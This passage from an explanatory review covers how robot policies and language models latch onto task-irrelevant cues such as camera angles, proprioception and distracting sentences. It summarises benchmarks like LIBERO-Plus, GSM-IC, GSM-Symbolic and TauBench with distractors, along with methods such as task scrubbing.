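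An earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, which de Haan and colleagues cite, gave a similar result. Networks that also received the car's recent path predicted unseen demonstrations better than networks without it, but they covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with wide variation). A practised driver acts consistently from one moment to the next, so any trace of the last action helps to predict the next one. The misleading correlation here comes from the demonstrator's habits, whereas in Suau and colleagues' mazes it came from the learner's own.

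De Haan and colleagues train one network on random subsets of the inputs to find the right ones. They then identify a good subset by letting the policy act, or by asking the demonstrator what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses only the case where the previous action is the misleading cue, and its method requires no such interaction.

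In camera images, the wrong cue may be another object. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may locate the cup by looking for the bowl, and then reach for the wrong place once someone moves the bowl.

### Scenes that give away the task

A policy can also act on the whole scene instead of the instruction. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, which combines many separately recorded data sets into a collection of more than a million robot episodes. In SIMPLER, a simulator that recreates the settings of two of these data sets, they told the policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the two. All three went to pick up a Coke instead, a task that occurs only in the other.

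The collection contains 182,158 task descriptions, but only 165 appear in more than one data set, and most of the data sets have fewer than ten tasks. Xing and colleagues also found that images within a data set look much alike and hardly overlap with those from other data sets. A policy can therefore recognise the data set from the background and guess the task without using the instruction.

Xing and colleagues derive a formula for how strongly a scene and a task are linked in such a collection. Let u be a relevant factor, such as the position of the target object, and v an irrelevant one, such as the camera angle. Suppose that two data sets of equal size share no values of u or v, and that u and v are independent within each.

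Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 for a factor with a single value, 1 for two equally likely values and 3 for eight. Specifying u takes 1 bit for the data set it comes from, plus the average entropy within the two data sets:

H(u) = 1 + [H(u₁) + H(u₂)]/2

The same holds for v. The camera angle reveals which data set an episode comes from, which is 1 bit of information about u. It reveals nothing more, because u and v are independent within each data set. The mutual information I(u, v) is therefore exactly 1 bit. Dividing it by the average of H(u) and H(v) gives the normalised mutual information:

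2 × I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)] = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the sum of the four entropies within the data sets, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂). If each factor has one value per data set, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the camera angle determines the task completely. If each has two equally likely values, C is 4 and the result is 0.5. If each has eight, C is 12 and the result is 0.25.

Diversity lowers this number without removing the shortcut, since the camera angle still identifies the data set with certainty. But with eight values per data set, determining u takes 4 bits, and the camera angle supplies only one. The policy has to get the other three from the object or the instruction, and either would supply the first bit as well. Varying only the camera angle doesn't have this effect. If each data set has a single task and eight camera angles, the formula gives 0.4, although the angle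 still fully determines the task.

### Breaking the link between scene and task

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The arm had to put a bowl on a plate, and each task had a different starting position for the bowl and an instruction to match. Half of the training data showed some starting positions from one range of camera angles, and the other half showed different positions from another range. The test swapped the ranges, so a policy that relied on the camera angle would reach for a place where there was no bowl.

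The experiment used three models: Diffusion Policy, which receives only images; MiniVLA, a small VLA; and π0, a VLA pretrained on large robot data sets. When each half of the data had little variety and the two halves were far apart, none of the models succeeded in the swapped test. All three began to succeed when the camera angles varied more within each half, or when the two ranges were closer together. Adding more bowl positions helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, which has no instruction to rely on.

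Some kinds of variety made the problem worse. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten by giving each task its own angle, MiniVLA's success in the swapped test dropped to zero. The change raised the normalised mutual information between camera angle and task from about 0.46, with five tasks per angle, to 1.

They also fine-tuned π0 on a real arm. The model learned to put a tissue bag on a plate from 20 demonstrations recorded by a camera on the left, and a snack bag from 20 recorded by a camera on the right. Both bags were on the table every time. They then swapped the cameras, and human raters scored each trial 1 for a clear shortcut, 0 for following the instruction and 0.5 for anything in between.

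| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, recorded from both sides | 0 | 75% |
| With generated images from the other side | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object helped even though the demonstrations still never showed the snack bag from the left or the tissue bag from the right. Each camera angle now appeared with two tasks, so the robot needed the instruction to choose between them. If the new task makes up half of the data from each side, the normalised mutual information between camera angle and task falls from 1 to 0.4. With only ten trials per condition, the exact rates are uncertain, but the improvement is large.

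Generating images from the other camera's position is data augmentation aimed at one known correlation. Xing and colleagues also swapped objects between scenes by cutting and pasting them in the images. This lowered π0's shortcut score from 1.0 to 0.68 in SIMPLER and from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot. They measured shortcut use instead of task completion in these tests because their method was crude, and they have not tried it on a dataset as large as Open X-Embodiment.

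Training on too many generated images can harm a policy. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a video generator that changes a demonstration's background and lighting but keeps its outlines, so the recorded movements still match the picture. They found that policies did not become steadily more robust as the share of generated video rose. They therefore choose the share before training, using a measure of how widely the data's visual features are spread relative to their average. They report that this improved success in new conditions by over 54%.

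### Same demonstrations, different shortcuts

Policies trained on the same demonstrations can differ widely in how often they take a shortcut, so the demonstrations aren't the whole cause. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) shows this by measuring each policy's shortcut rate. Training pairs task A with cue A and task B with cue B, where a cue might be a camera angle or a background, and the test swaps the cues. The shortcut rate is the share of test episodes in which the policy attempts the task paired with that episode's cue in training.

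In LIBERO, with two tasks and widely separated camera angles, π0 took the shortcut in 99% of crossed episodes. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never took it, but completed only 10% of the crossed tasks. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced SmolVLA's vision-language model with an older version, the shortcut rate rose to 45%. The rate was also high with Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average benchmark score of the vision-language models they compared.

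These vision-language models were trained on different data before the robot demonstrations, so data may still explain some of the difference. Even so, a developer can reduce shortcuts through the choice of model, without collecting new demonstrations.

Gerigk and colleagues also propose a way to estimate a model's tendency to take shortcuts without running the robot. In each model, they average the internal signals from which it computes its actions, and call the result h. They compare h for a crossed observation with two averages from the original pairs: c_task, which has the same instruction, and c_cue, which has the same cue. The action margin is

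m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

The margin is positive when h is closer to c_cue, the average for the cue, and negative when h is closer to c_task, the average for the instructed task. For example, if the two averages are 5 apart and h is 4 from c_task and 1 from c_cue, the margin is 0.6.

The margin predicted the shortcut rate well. Across 21 combinations (seven models and three distances between the camera angles), ranking by margin gave nearly the same order as ranking by shortcut rate. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, was 0.83. A developer can compute the margin from training images by swapping their instructions, provided that both tasks make sense in each scene.

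Gerigk and colleagues then blocked one type of input at a time in each layer of the network. In early layers, the images pushed the signals towards the cue. In SmolVLA, the instruction corrected most of this in later layers, but in models prone to shortcuts, the correction was weak or went the wrong way.

### Task scrubbing

Task scrubbing is a training method meant to give the instruction more influence. An extra classifier tries to identify the task from the average of the image features. Training adjusts the classifier to improve its guesses, and adjusts the visual part of the policy to make those guesses worse. (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues' method for images does something similar to hide which environment an observation comes from.) The combined loss is

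action error + w × classifier error

with the sign of the classifier's gradient reversed when it reaches the visual part. The weight w controls the strength of the scrubbing.

The cue stays in the input and even in the features, since a simple classifier trained on them afterwards could still identify the task. Gerigk and colleagues think scrubbing works because the features keep changing during training, which makes the instruction a more reliable way to identify the task.

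They tested the method with three kinds of cue. In LIBERO, the cue was the camera angle. In RoboTwin, another simulator, a two-armed robot had to place a cube on a mat to the left or right, and the background was brown for one task and white for the other. A real robot had to place a cup on the left or right, and both the cup's colour and a towel in the background matched the task. The table shows percentages before and after scrubbing:

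| Test | Model | Success, crossed | Shortcut rate | Success, original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| LIBERO | π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| RoboTwin | SmolVLA | 5 → 86 | 0 → 0 | 98 → 95 |
| RoboTwin | π0 | 0 → 62 | 100 → 0 | 94 → 85 |
| RoboTwin | π0.5 | 0 → 39 | 100 → 39 | 97 → 57 |
| Real robot | SmolVLA | 47.5 → 92.5 | 27.5 → 0 | 100 → 97.5 |
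| Real robot | SmolVLA, older vision-language model | 0 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 97.5 |

The simulated results are averages over three training runs, and each real-robot result comes from a single run. Scrubbing was least reliable with π0.5, the successor to π0. In LIBERO it worked in two of the three runs, but in the third the shortcut rate stayed at about 90%. Success on the original pairs also fell by 21 points in LIBERO and 40 in RoboTwin. The classifier can't distinguish a misleading cue from a useful visual feature that differs between the tasks, so scrubbing may have damaged features the policy needed.

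The improvements would be harder to achieve in practice than they look, because Gerigk and colleagues chose w partly by checking which value worked best in the crossed tests. A developer who doesn't know the cue can't run those tests, and the paper offers no reliable way to choose w from the training conditions alone. Gerigk and colleagues also chose w separately for each model and simulator, with values from 0.175 to 12. The experiments covered only two tasks at a time.

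Penalising the policy's attention to images was less effective. With this penalty, the instruction accounted for more than 90% of the combined measured influence of instruction and cue on the internal signals in every model tested. Yet π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed episodes and π0.5 in 79%.

### Removing an input altogether

A designer can also delete an input that misleads the policy. Many robot policies receive proprioception, meaning readings of the robot's own position, such as its joint angles or the location of its hand. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high, then changed the height. The table shows successes out of 30 trials:

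| Input | 72 cm | 80 cm (training) | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and position readings | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| The same, with random noise added to the height reading | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Images only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Images only, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

Removing the readings raised average success across several tasks from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% when objects were in new horizontal positions. More varied demonstrations helped much less. When Zhao and colleagues kept the readings and collected data at ten table heights from 75 to 84 cm, average success at 72 and 90 cm reached only 12%.

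When Zhao and colleagues kept the readings but corrected them for the change in table height, the robot succeeded in every trial, so the readings themselves were not harmful. The robot had learned to rely on the absolute height of its hand, and the table's height had never changed in training.

Whether the robot can do without the readings depends on how the policy specifies movements. In these experiments, the policy specified how far to move the hand from its current position. If the wrist camera shows the same view, the same movement is correct at any table height, so the height is irrelevant. If the policy specifies changes in joint angles instead, the correct changes depend on how the arm is bent, which may not be visible in the camera view. Policies that specified joint changes without the readings worked at the training height but failed every trial at new heights and positions. How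 the designer defines the actions can therefore make an input irrelevant without changing the physical task.

Removing the overhead camera also raised success from 0% to 100% with the table at 100 cm, and from 0% to 80% with the pen holder moved by 20 cm. A wrist camera moves with the hand, so it can show the same close view as in training even when the overhead view has changed. Removing the overhead camera works only if the wrist cameras show everything the task requires.

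Deleting an input also has drawbacks. Zhao and colleagues warn that policies that use only images may need retraining when the background changes, and that an unused second arm sometimes moves unexpectedly. In *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), when researchers removed most of the arm from the scene camera's images, π0.5 succeeded in 18.7% of episodes without position readings and 63.3% with them.

Wrist cameras were even harder to replace. In the same work, removing the objects from the wrist camera's images reduced success from about 95% to at most 2.7%, although the scene camera still showed them. This shows how much these policies depended on the wrist view they had trained with. A policy trained without it might do better.

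Other methods keep an input but limit when the policy can rely on it. Gerigk and colleagues describe AC-VLA, which removes the wrist camera's view only while the gripper is closed. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, do something similar during training. They first let an image-only policy control a simulated robot, but replaced ten steps with ones chosen by a policy that also had position readings. The replacement made little difference while the arm was continuing a movement, but it lowered performance when the arm had to locate its next target.

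The position readings are simple and predict most of the demonstrator's actions, so the network learns from them quickly and learns less from the images. Lu and colleagues estimate the probability ρ that the robot is switching between movements. During training, they multiply the updates to the part of the network that processes the readings by 1 − ρ, so this part learns least from moments when a switch is likely. The resulting policies outperformed policies that used only images and policies trained with the readings hidden at random. However, the gripper always started in the same position and only the objects moved, so these tests didn't repeat the change in table height that had been so damaging.

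### How policies cope with changed scenes

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,030 altered versions of LIBERO tasks. Each changes the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the arrangement of objects.

The table below gives success rates in per cent for four of these changes. The first three policies are from the original study, and π0 and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in over 94% of unaltered tasks. The last three are a policy from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) that describes movements relative to a local frame of reference, the policy from *ΔWAM* (2026), and ABot-M0, which *RoboSeed* (2026) tested without extra training.

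| Policy | Background | Camera | Starting pose | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 81.4 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 58.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 93.3 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 79.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 93.6 | 10.4 | 38.7 | 70.5 |
| Local frame of reference | 93.3 | 69.7 | 66.0 | 80.1 |
| ΔWAM | 94.1 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 91.2 |
| ABot-M0 | 94.1 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 83.9 |

The simplest case is a new background, which only gives an irrelevant input new values, and most of these policies handle it well. A moved camera is harder because every relevant object appears in a different place in the image, even though the correct arm movement stays the same. The policy has to account for the camera's position before it can disregard it. The starting pose is a relevant input because it determines how the arm has to move.

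Robustness to one kind of change often doesn't carry over to another. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeded in 88.1% of tasks with noisy images and lost nothing when the instruction was reworded, but succeeded in only 9.8% when the camera moved. OpenVLA-OFT showed a similar trade-off without its wrist camera, losing 46 points under camera changes but gaining 7 under changes of starting pose.

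Training on varied scenes helped with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations from such scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose. They altered the training scenes in the same ways as the test scenes, so the camera result doesn't show how well the policy would perform under a kind of change that was absent from training.

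Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene made little difference to several of the policies, which had correctly learned to ignore them. But moving the target object caused a large drop in performance, which suggests that the policies had partly memorised where to reach.

High scores on reworded instructions can be misleading for a related reason. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and on one group of tasks it did about as well as before. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero and the robot tended to carry out the original task. The scene had made the instruction redundant in training, much as the fixed layout made the coin redundant in CoinRun. A policy that ignores its instructions will pass any test that only rewords them, so even with a score like ΔWAM's 91.2%, it takes a second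 test in which the instruction asks for something else to show that the policy follows instructions.

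## Language models and irrelevant text

A large language model is also a learned policy. It receives a text and chooses the next piece of text, which can include a command or a mouse click if the model controls a computer. If the task is to solve a problem, the return is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Experimenters can therefore vary an irrelevant sentence in the problem, as others varied wall colours and video backgrounds.

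The experimenters who moved the coin in CoinRun knew that it had been at the end of every training level. Companies that train large language models, however, rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a test problem is out-of-distribution. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that a model may cope with irrelevant text because it has learned to ignore such text in general, or only because its training data happened to include similar problems.

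### One extra sentence

The answer to the problem "A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each. How many rolls does she bake?" is 48, and it does not change if we add that five of the rolls are slightly darker than the others. A model that then answers 43 has subtracted a number it should have ignored. The drop in accuracy over many such problems measures how easily irrelevant text misleads the model.

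In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a test called GSM-IC. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, and made several altered versions of each by adding a single irrelevant sentence. The sentences varied in topic, in whether they mentioned people related to the characters, and in the size of their numbers. With a worked example in the prompt, OpenAI's Codex solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every altered version for only 6 of the 100 problems.

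That last figure is not as bad as it looks, because the sample contained about 40 versions of each problem. A model that solved each version independently with 95% probability would solve all 40 only 13% of the time. The fall from 95.0% may also overstate the effect, because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved. The same prompt solved only 60.3% of ordinary GSM8K problems, so even a harmless rewording might have lowered the score. Comparing types of added sentence avoids this selection bias and still shows a large effect. Accuracy was 80.7% when the sentence was off-topic and 63.1% when it was on the topic of the problem.

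Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the drop from 95.0%. Using a worked example that contained an irrelevant sentence had a similar effect. Taking a majority vote over 20 answers raised accuracy to 88.1%.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made the extra statement harder to dismiss. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are a bit smaller than average. Models tended to subtract the five. The table shows accuracy in per cent on problems built from the same templates, with and without such "no-op" statements:

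| Model | Without the statement | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the problems in the training data contained only the information needed to solve them. If so, using every number in a problem was a shortcut that worked throughout training but failed once the no-op statement was added. This explanation is plausible, but they could not inspect the data. Showing the models eight worked solutions to other versions of the same question did not restore accuracy for some of them, although a few models that were weaker overall did much better with these examples.

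Some of these mistakes may come from the reasonable assumption that people include details in a question for a reason. In one problem, the task is to work out how much more the loaves in a purchase cost than the muffins, "if we plan to donate" some of each. The o1 models subtracted the donated items, and a person might do the same. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children and adults worse at solving problems.

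### Newer models

These scores come from models from 2024 or earlier. By 2025, models did much better on GSM-IC. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that the reasoning models they tested, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, kept high accuracy on it. GSM-IC had been public for two years by then, so part of the improvement could come from training on the test itself or on similar problems.

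*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models on four-step deductions with up to 128 irrelevant rules in the prompt. Most models remained stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and several, including qwen3.5-9b and gpt-oss:20b, made no mistakes with 128. But deepseek-r1:14b's accuracy fell to 65% with 64. Neither a model's size nor training for reasoning reliably predicted how well it did.

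Many recent models can therefore cope with a large amount of irrelevant text. This doesn't show that the no-op problem is solved, because an unused rule in a logic puzzle may be less likely to mislead a model than the detail about five small kiwis. The benchmark also excludes the leading closed models of 2026.

### Controlling the amount of irrelevant text

Yang and colleagues wanted to vary the number of distractors without changing the solution. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, represents each problem as a graph in which an arrow runs from one quantity to another if the second depends on the first. Suppose a red box holds 3 pens, a blue box holds 1 more than the red box, and a green box holds twice as many as the blue box. If the question is about the blue box, the solution runs from red to blue, and green is a distractor because blue doesn't depend on it. The relevant quantities are the ancestors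 of the answer, similar to the ancestors of the reward that Zhang, Lyle and colleagues keep.

A program builds the graph in three steps:

1. It generates a set of linked quantities and finds the path that leads to the answer.
2. It adds a chosen number of distractors, with arrows that never lead back into that path.
3. It turns each link into a sentence and shuffles the relevant and irrelevant sentences together.

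A second program then checks every step of the model's solution. Its measures include step accuracy, which requires every calculation to be correct, and path accuracy, which requires the solution to include every necessary quantity and no others. A model that also works out the green box fails on path accuracy even if its final answer is right.

On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Accuracy on the final answer also fell but remained relatively high. Yang and colleagues report that distractors harm performance more on longer problems, and they describe the error rate as a power of the number of distractors. They give an exponent of 0.49 for Grok-3-Beta on five-step problems. But its step error rate rose from 57% to 81%, which implies an exponent of only about 0.13, so their formula isn't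 reliable here.

### Training with distractors

To know what a model had trained on, Yang and colleagues trained one themselves, starting from a Llama model with one billion parameters. They used 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps and tested the model on problems with up to 22. The original Llama's training data remain unknown, but the range of this additional training is clear. These are the step accuracies in per cent:

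| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | 16–22 steps, with distractors | 16–22 steps, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| Few | 64.8 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Medium number | 65.8 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Many | 78.0 | 18.6 | 19.9 |
| Mixed | 73.2 | 15.3 | 15.6 |

Within the training range, every kind of distractor training helped greatly. On longer problems, training with many distractors raised accuracy from 13.2% to 18.6% and mixed training raised it slightly, but training with few or a medium number lowered it.

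Yang and colleagues conclude that difficult distractors produce the most robust models, but the evidence for longer problems is weak. According to their appendix, the "few" condition adds no distractors to problems with 11 or more steps and at most two to shorter ones. This is close to training without distractors, yet the resulting model scored 10 points lower than the one trained without them when both were tested on long problems with no distractors. If something other than distractors can shift the score by 10 points, a 5-point gain may be weak evidence that distractors help.

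Increasing problem length lowered accuracy far more than adding distractors did. The model trained with many distractors solved 82.3% of problems without distractors when their length was within the training range, and 19.9% when they were longer. Adding distractors to the longer problems lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point. The model had learned to ignore irrelevant quantities, but this did not teach it to carry out longer calculations. A search that used another network to score each step raised accuracy on longer problems from 18.6% to 24.2%.

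### Longer reasoning

Gema and colleagues looked for cases in which more reasoning makes a model less likely to notice that a sentence is irrelevant. In their simplest task, they tell the model that you have an apple and an orange, insert up to five mathematical statements or pieces of computer code, and ask how many fruits you have, to which the answer is always 2.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked the model for more or less reasoning. In the natural version, they let the model set the length, drew five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. The natural version is harder to interpret, because a confused model might write more and also make more mistakes, without the length causing the mistakes.

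The results differed by model family:

- Claude: Opus 4's accuracy on the mathematical distractors fell from nearly 100% with little or no reasoning to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning, in both versions. With code distractors in the controlled version, it fell to about 80%.
- OpenAI's o-series: o3 was fairly stable with mathematical distractors, and in the controlled version longer reasoning improved its accuracy with code distractors. It had more trouble with trivial questions that resembled famous paradoxes. Adding distractors to these questions raised its accuracy, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.
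- DeepSeek: with five mathematical distractors, R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. This happened only in the natural version.
- Qwen: Qwen3-32B also became less accurate on the mathematical task as its own reasoning grew longer.

The evidence that longer reasoning itself causes distraction is therefore strongest for Claude Opus 4. For R1, longer reasoning may only be a symptom of confusion. Gema and colleagues read some of the reasoning and found that models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and tried to use everything in the prompt. The researchers designed these tasks to expose such failures, and longer reasoning caused no comparable decline on GSM-IC.

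In another task, models predicted students' grades from details such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time had by far the strongest correlation with the real grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Adding 16 examples of students and their grades to the prompt largely corrected this by giving the model evidence about which inputs mattered.

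*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that, among models that answer questions about images, versions tuned for reasoning generally mentioned irrelevant visual cues more often than the models they came from. They also did so more often in wrong answers. Mentioning a cue is not in itself a mistake, since a model may do so to dismiss it.

### Agents that act in software

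An agent that uses software takes many actions in a row, so one irrelevant message can affect everything that follows. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested models on TauBench, where they act as customer-service agents and use tools to handle requests. The researchers added either a random document, someone else's unrelated chat or a text that another language model had written to resemble the task without helping to solve it. The table gives scores in per cent for the retail tasks, using a measure that requires success in repeated attempts:

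| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat | Look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 63.5 | 37.7 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 63.9 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 26.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.8 | 56.9 | 32.2 | 25.4 |

The effects on the airline tasks were mostly smaller. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 52% to between 40% and 44%, depending on the added text. The models date from 2025, and some conditions are fairer tests than others. In real customer service, an earlier chat is usually relevant, so it is sensible for a model to take it into account.

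Lee and colleagues report drops of up to 80% in average score across their 11 tests, but this figure depends heavily on their use of the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. The 80% drop came from an 8-billion-parameter model whose retail score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. An ordinary average of its 11 scores falls by about 45%, which is still a large drop.

Lee and colleagues also gave models tools such as a document search and a calculator. The tools improved results on clean inputs, but when the inputs contained irrelevant text, the models did worse with tools than without them. The researchers suggest that agents rely too heavily on tool outputs and carry early mistakes into later steps.

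Before training, a small Qwen model's average score with look-alike text was 24.6. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised it to 31.5, and an extra reward for identifying the useful information raised it to 33.4. Most of the gain thus came from training with distractors present. Fine-tuning on example answers lowered the score to 16.7.

A success rate can miss some distractions, because an agent may complete its task and also do something unnecessary. *No More, No Less* (2026) found that many failures of agents that type commands in a terminal were of this kind. It also found that MiniMax-M2.7 resisted fewer distractors when they matched the task more closely: 88% of those with nothing specific to the task, 68% of those that matched the files it was working with, and 50% of those that matched the task itself. *Caution for the Environment* (2024) also records distraction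 separately, scoring each action of a screen-reading agent as correct, distracted or invalid.

On-screen content unrelated to the user's goal can still affect what the agent has to do. *ENVS* (2026) introduces OSWorld-Noisy, which adds notifications, dialog boxes and another user's activity to a standard set of desktop tasks. The interruptions never type or click in windows they did not open and never touch the files used for scoring, and the agent can always recover within a few actions. But if a dialog box covers a button the agent needs to click, the agent will fail unless it first closes or moves the box. The box therefore isn't a task-irrelevant input in the strict sense, because it changes what the agent's actions do.

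### Ignoring a sentence and merging situations

A model that still answers 48 after reading about the darker rolls passes the test, but so does a model that ignores every sentence after the first, like the robots that ignored their instructions. A fair test needs a matching problem in which the extra sentence matters. For example, if the baker throws away five burnt rolls and the question is how many are left, the answer is 43.

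Even success on both problems would reveal little about how the model groups situations. It may represent the darker rolls in full and then leave them out of its calculation, much as DreamerV3 stored the background and still controlled the robot arm well. Keeping this information can also be right, because the user may next ask how many rolls are not darker than the rest, and the two versions of the text need different answers to that question. An outcome-preserving grouping over the whole conversation would therefore separate the two versions, just as it separates the taxi's destinations before the passenger gets in.

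Text can also affect an answer without containing any of the facts needed for it. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina. The model's top responses included "love" and "football", but they shifted towards Spanish when a sentence about Russia's primary language came first. The added sentence contains no facts about Argentina, but it indicates that the answer should be a language. A model that always ignored such sentences would lose useful information.

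Tests that add a sentence also don't examine whether a model treats problems as the same when they look different but require the same calculation, as with the baker's trays and six shelves of eight books each. Mirzadeh and colleagues came closer to testing this when they changed only the names in a problem. Accuracy still varied, though less than when they changed the numbers. Equal accuracy would not prove that a model treated the problems as the same, since it could have learned to solve each one separately.

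A direct test would need pairs of situations where each possible action has the same consequences in both, such as two desktops that differ only in their wallpaper. The experimenter could then compare the model's internal representations of the two situations, using a measure like Luo and colleagues' denoising factor.
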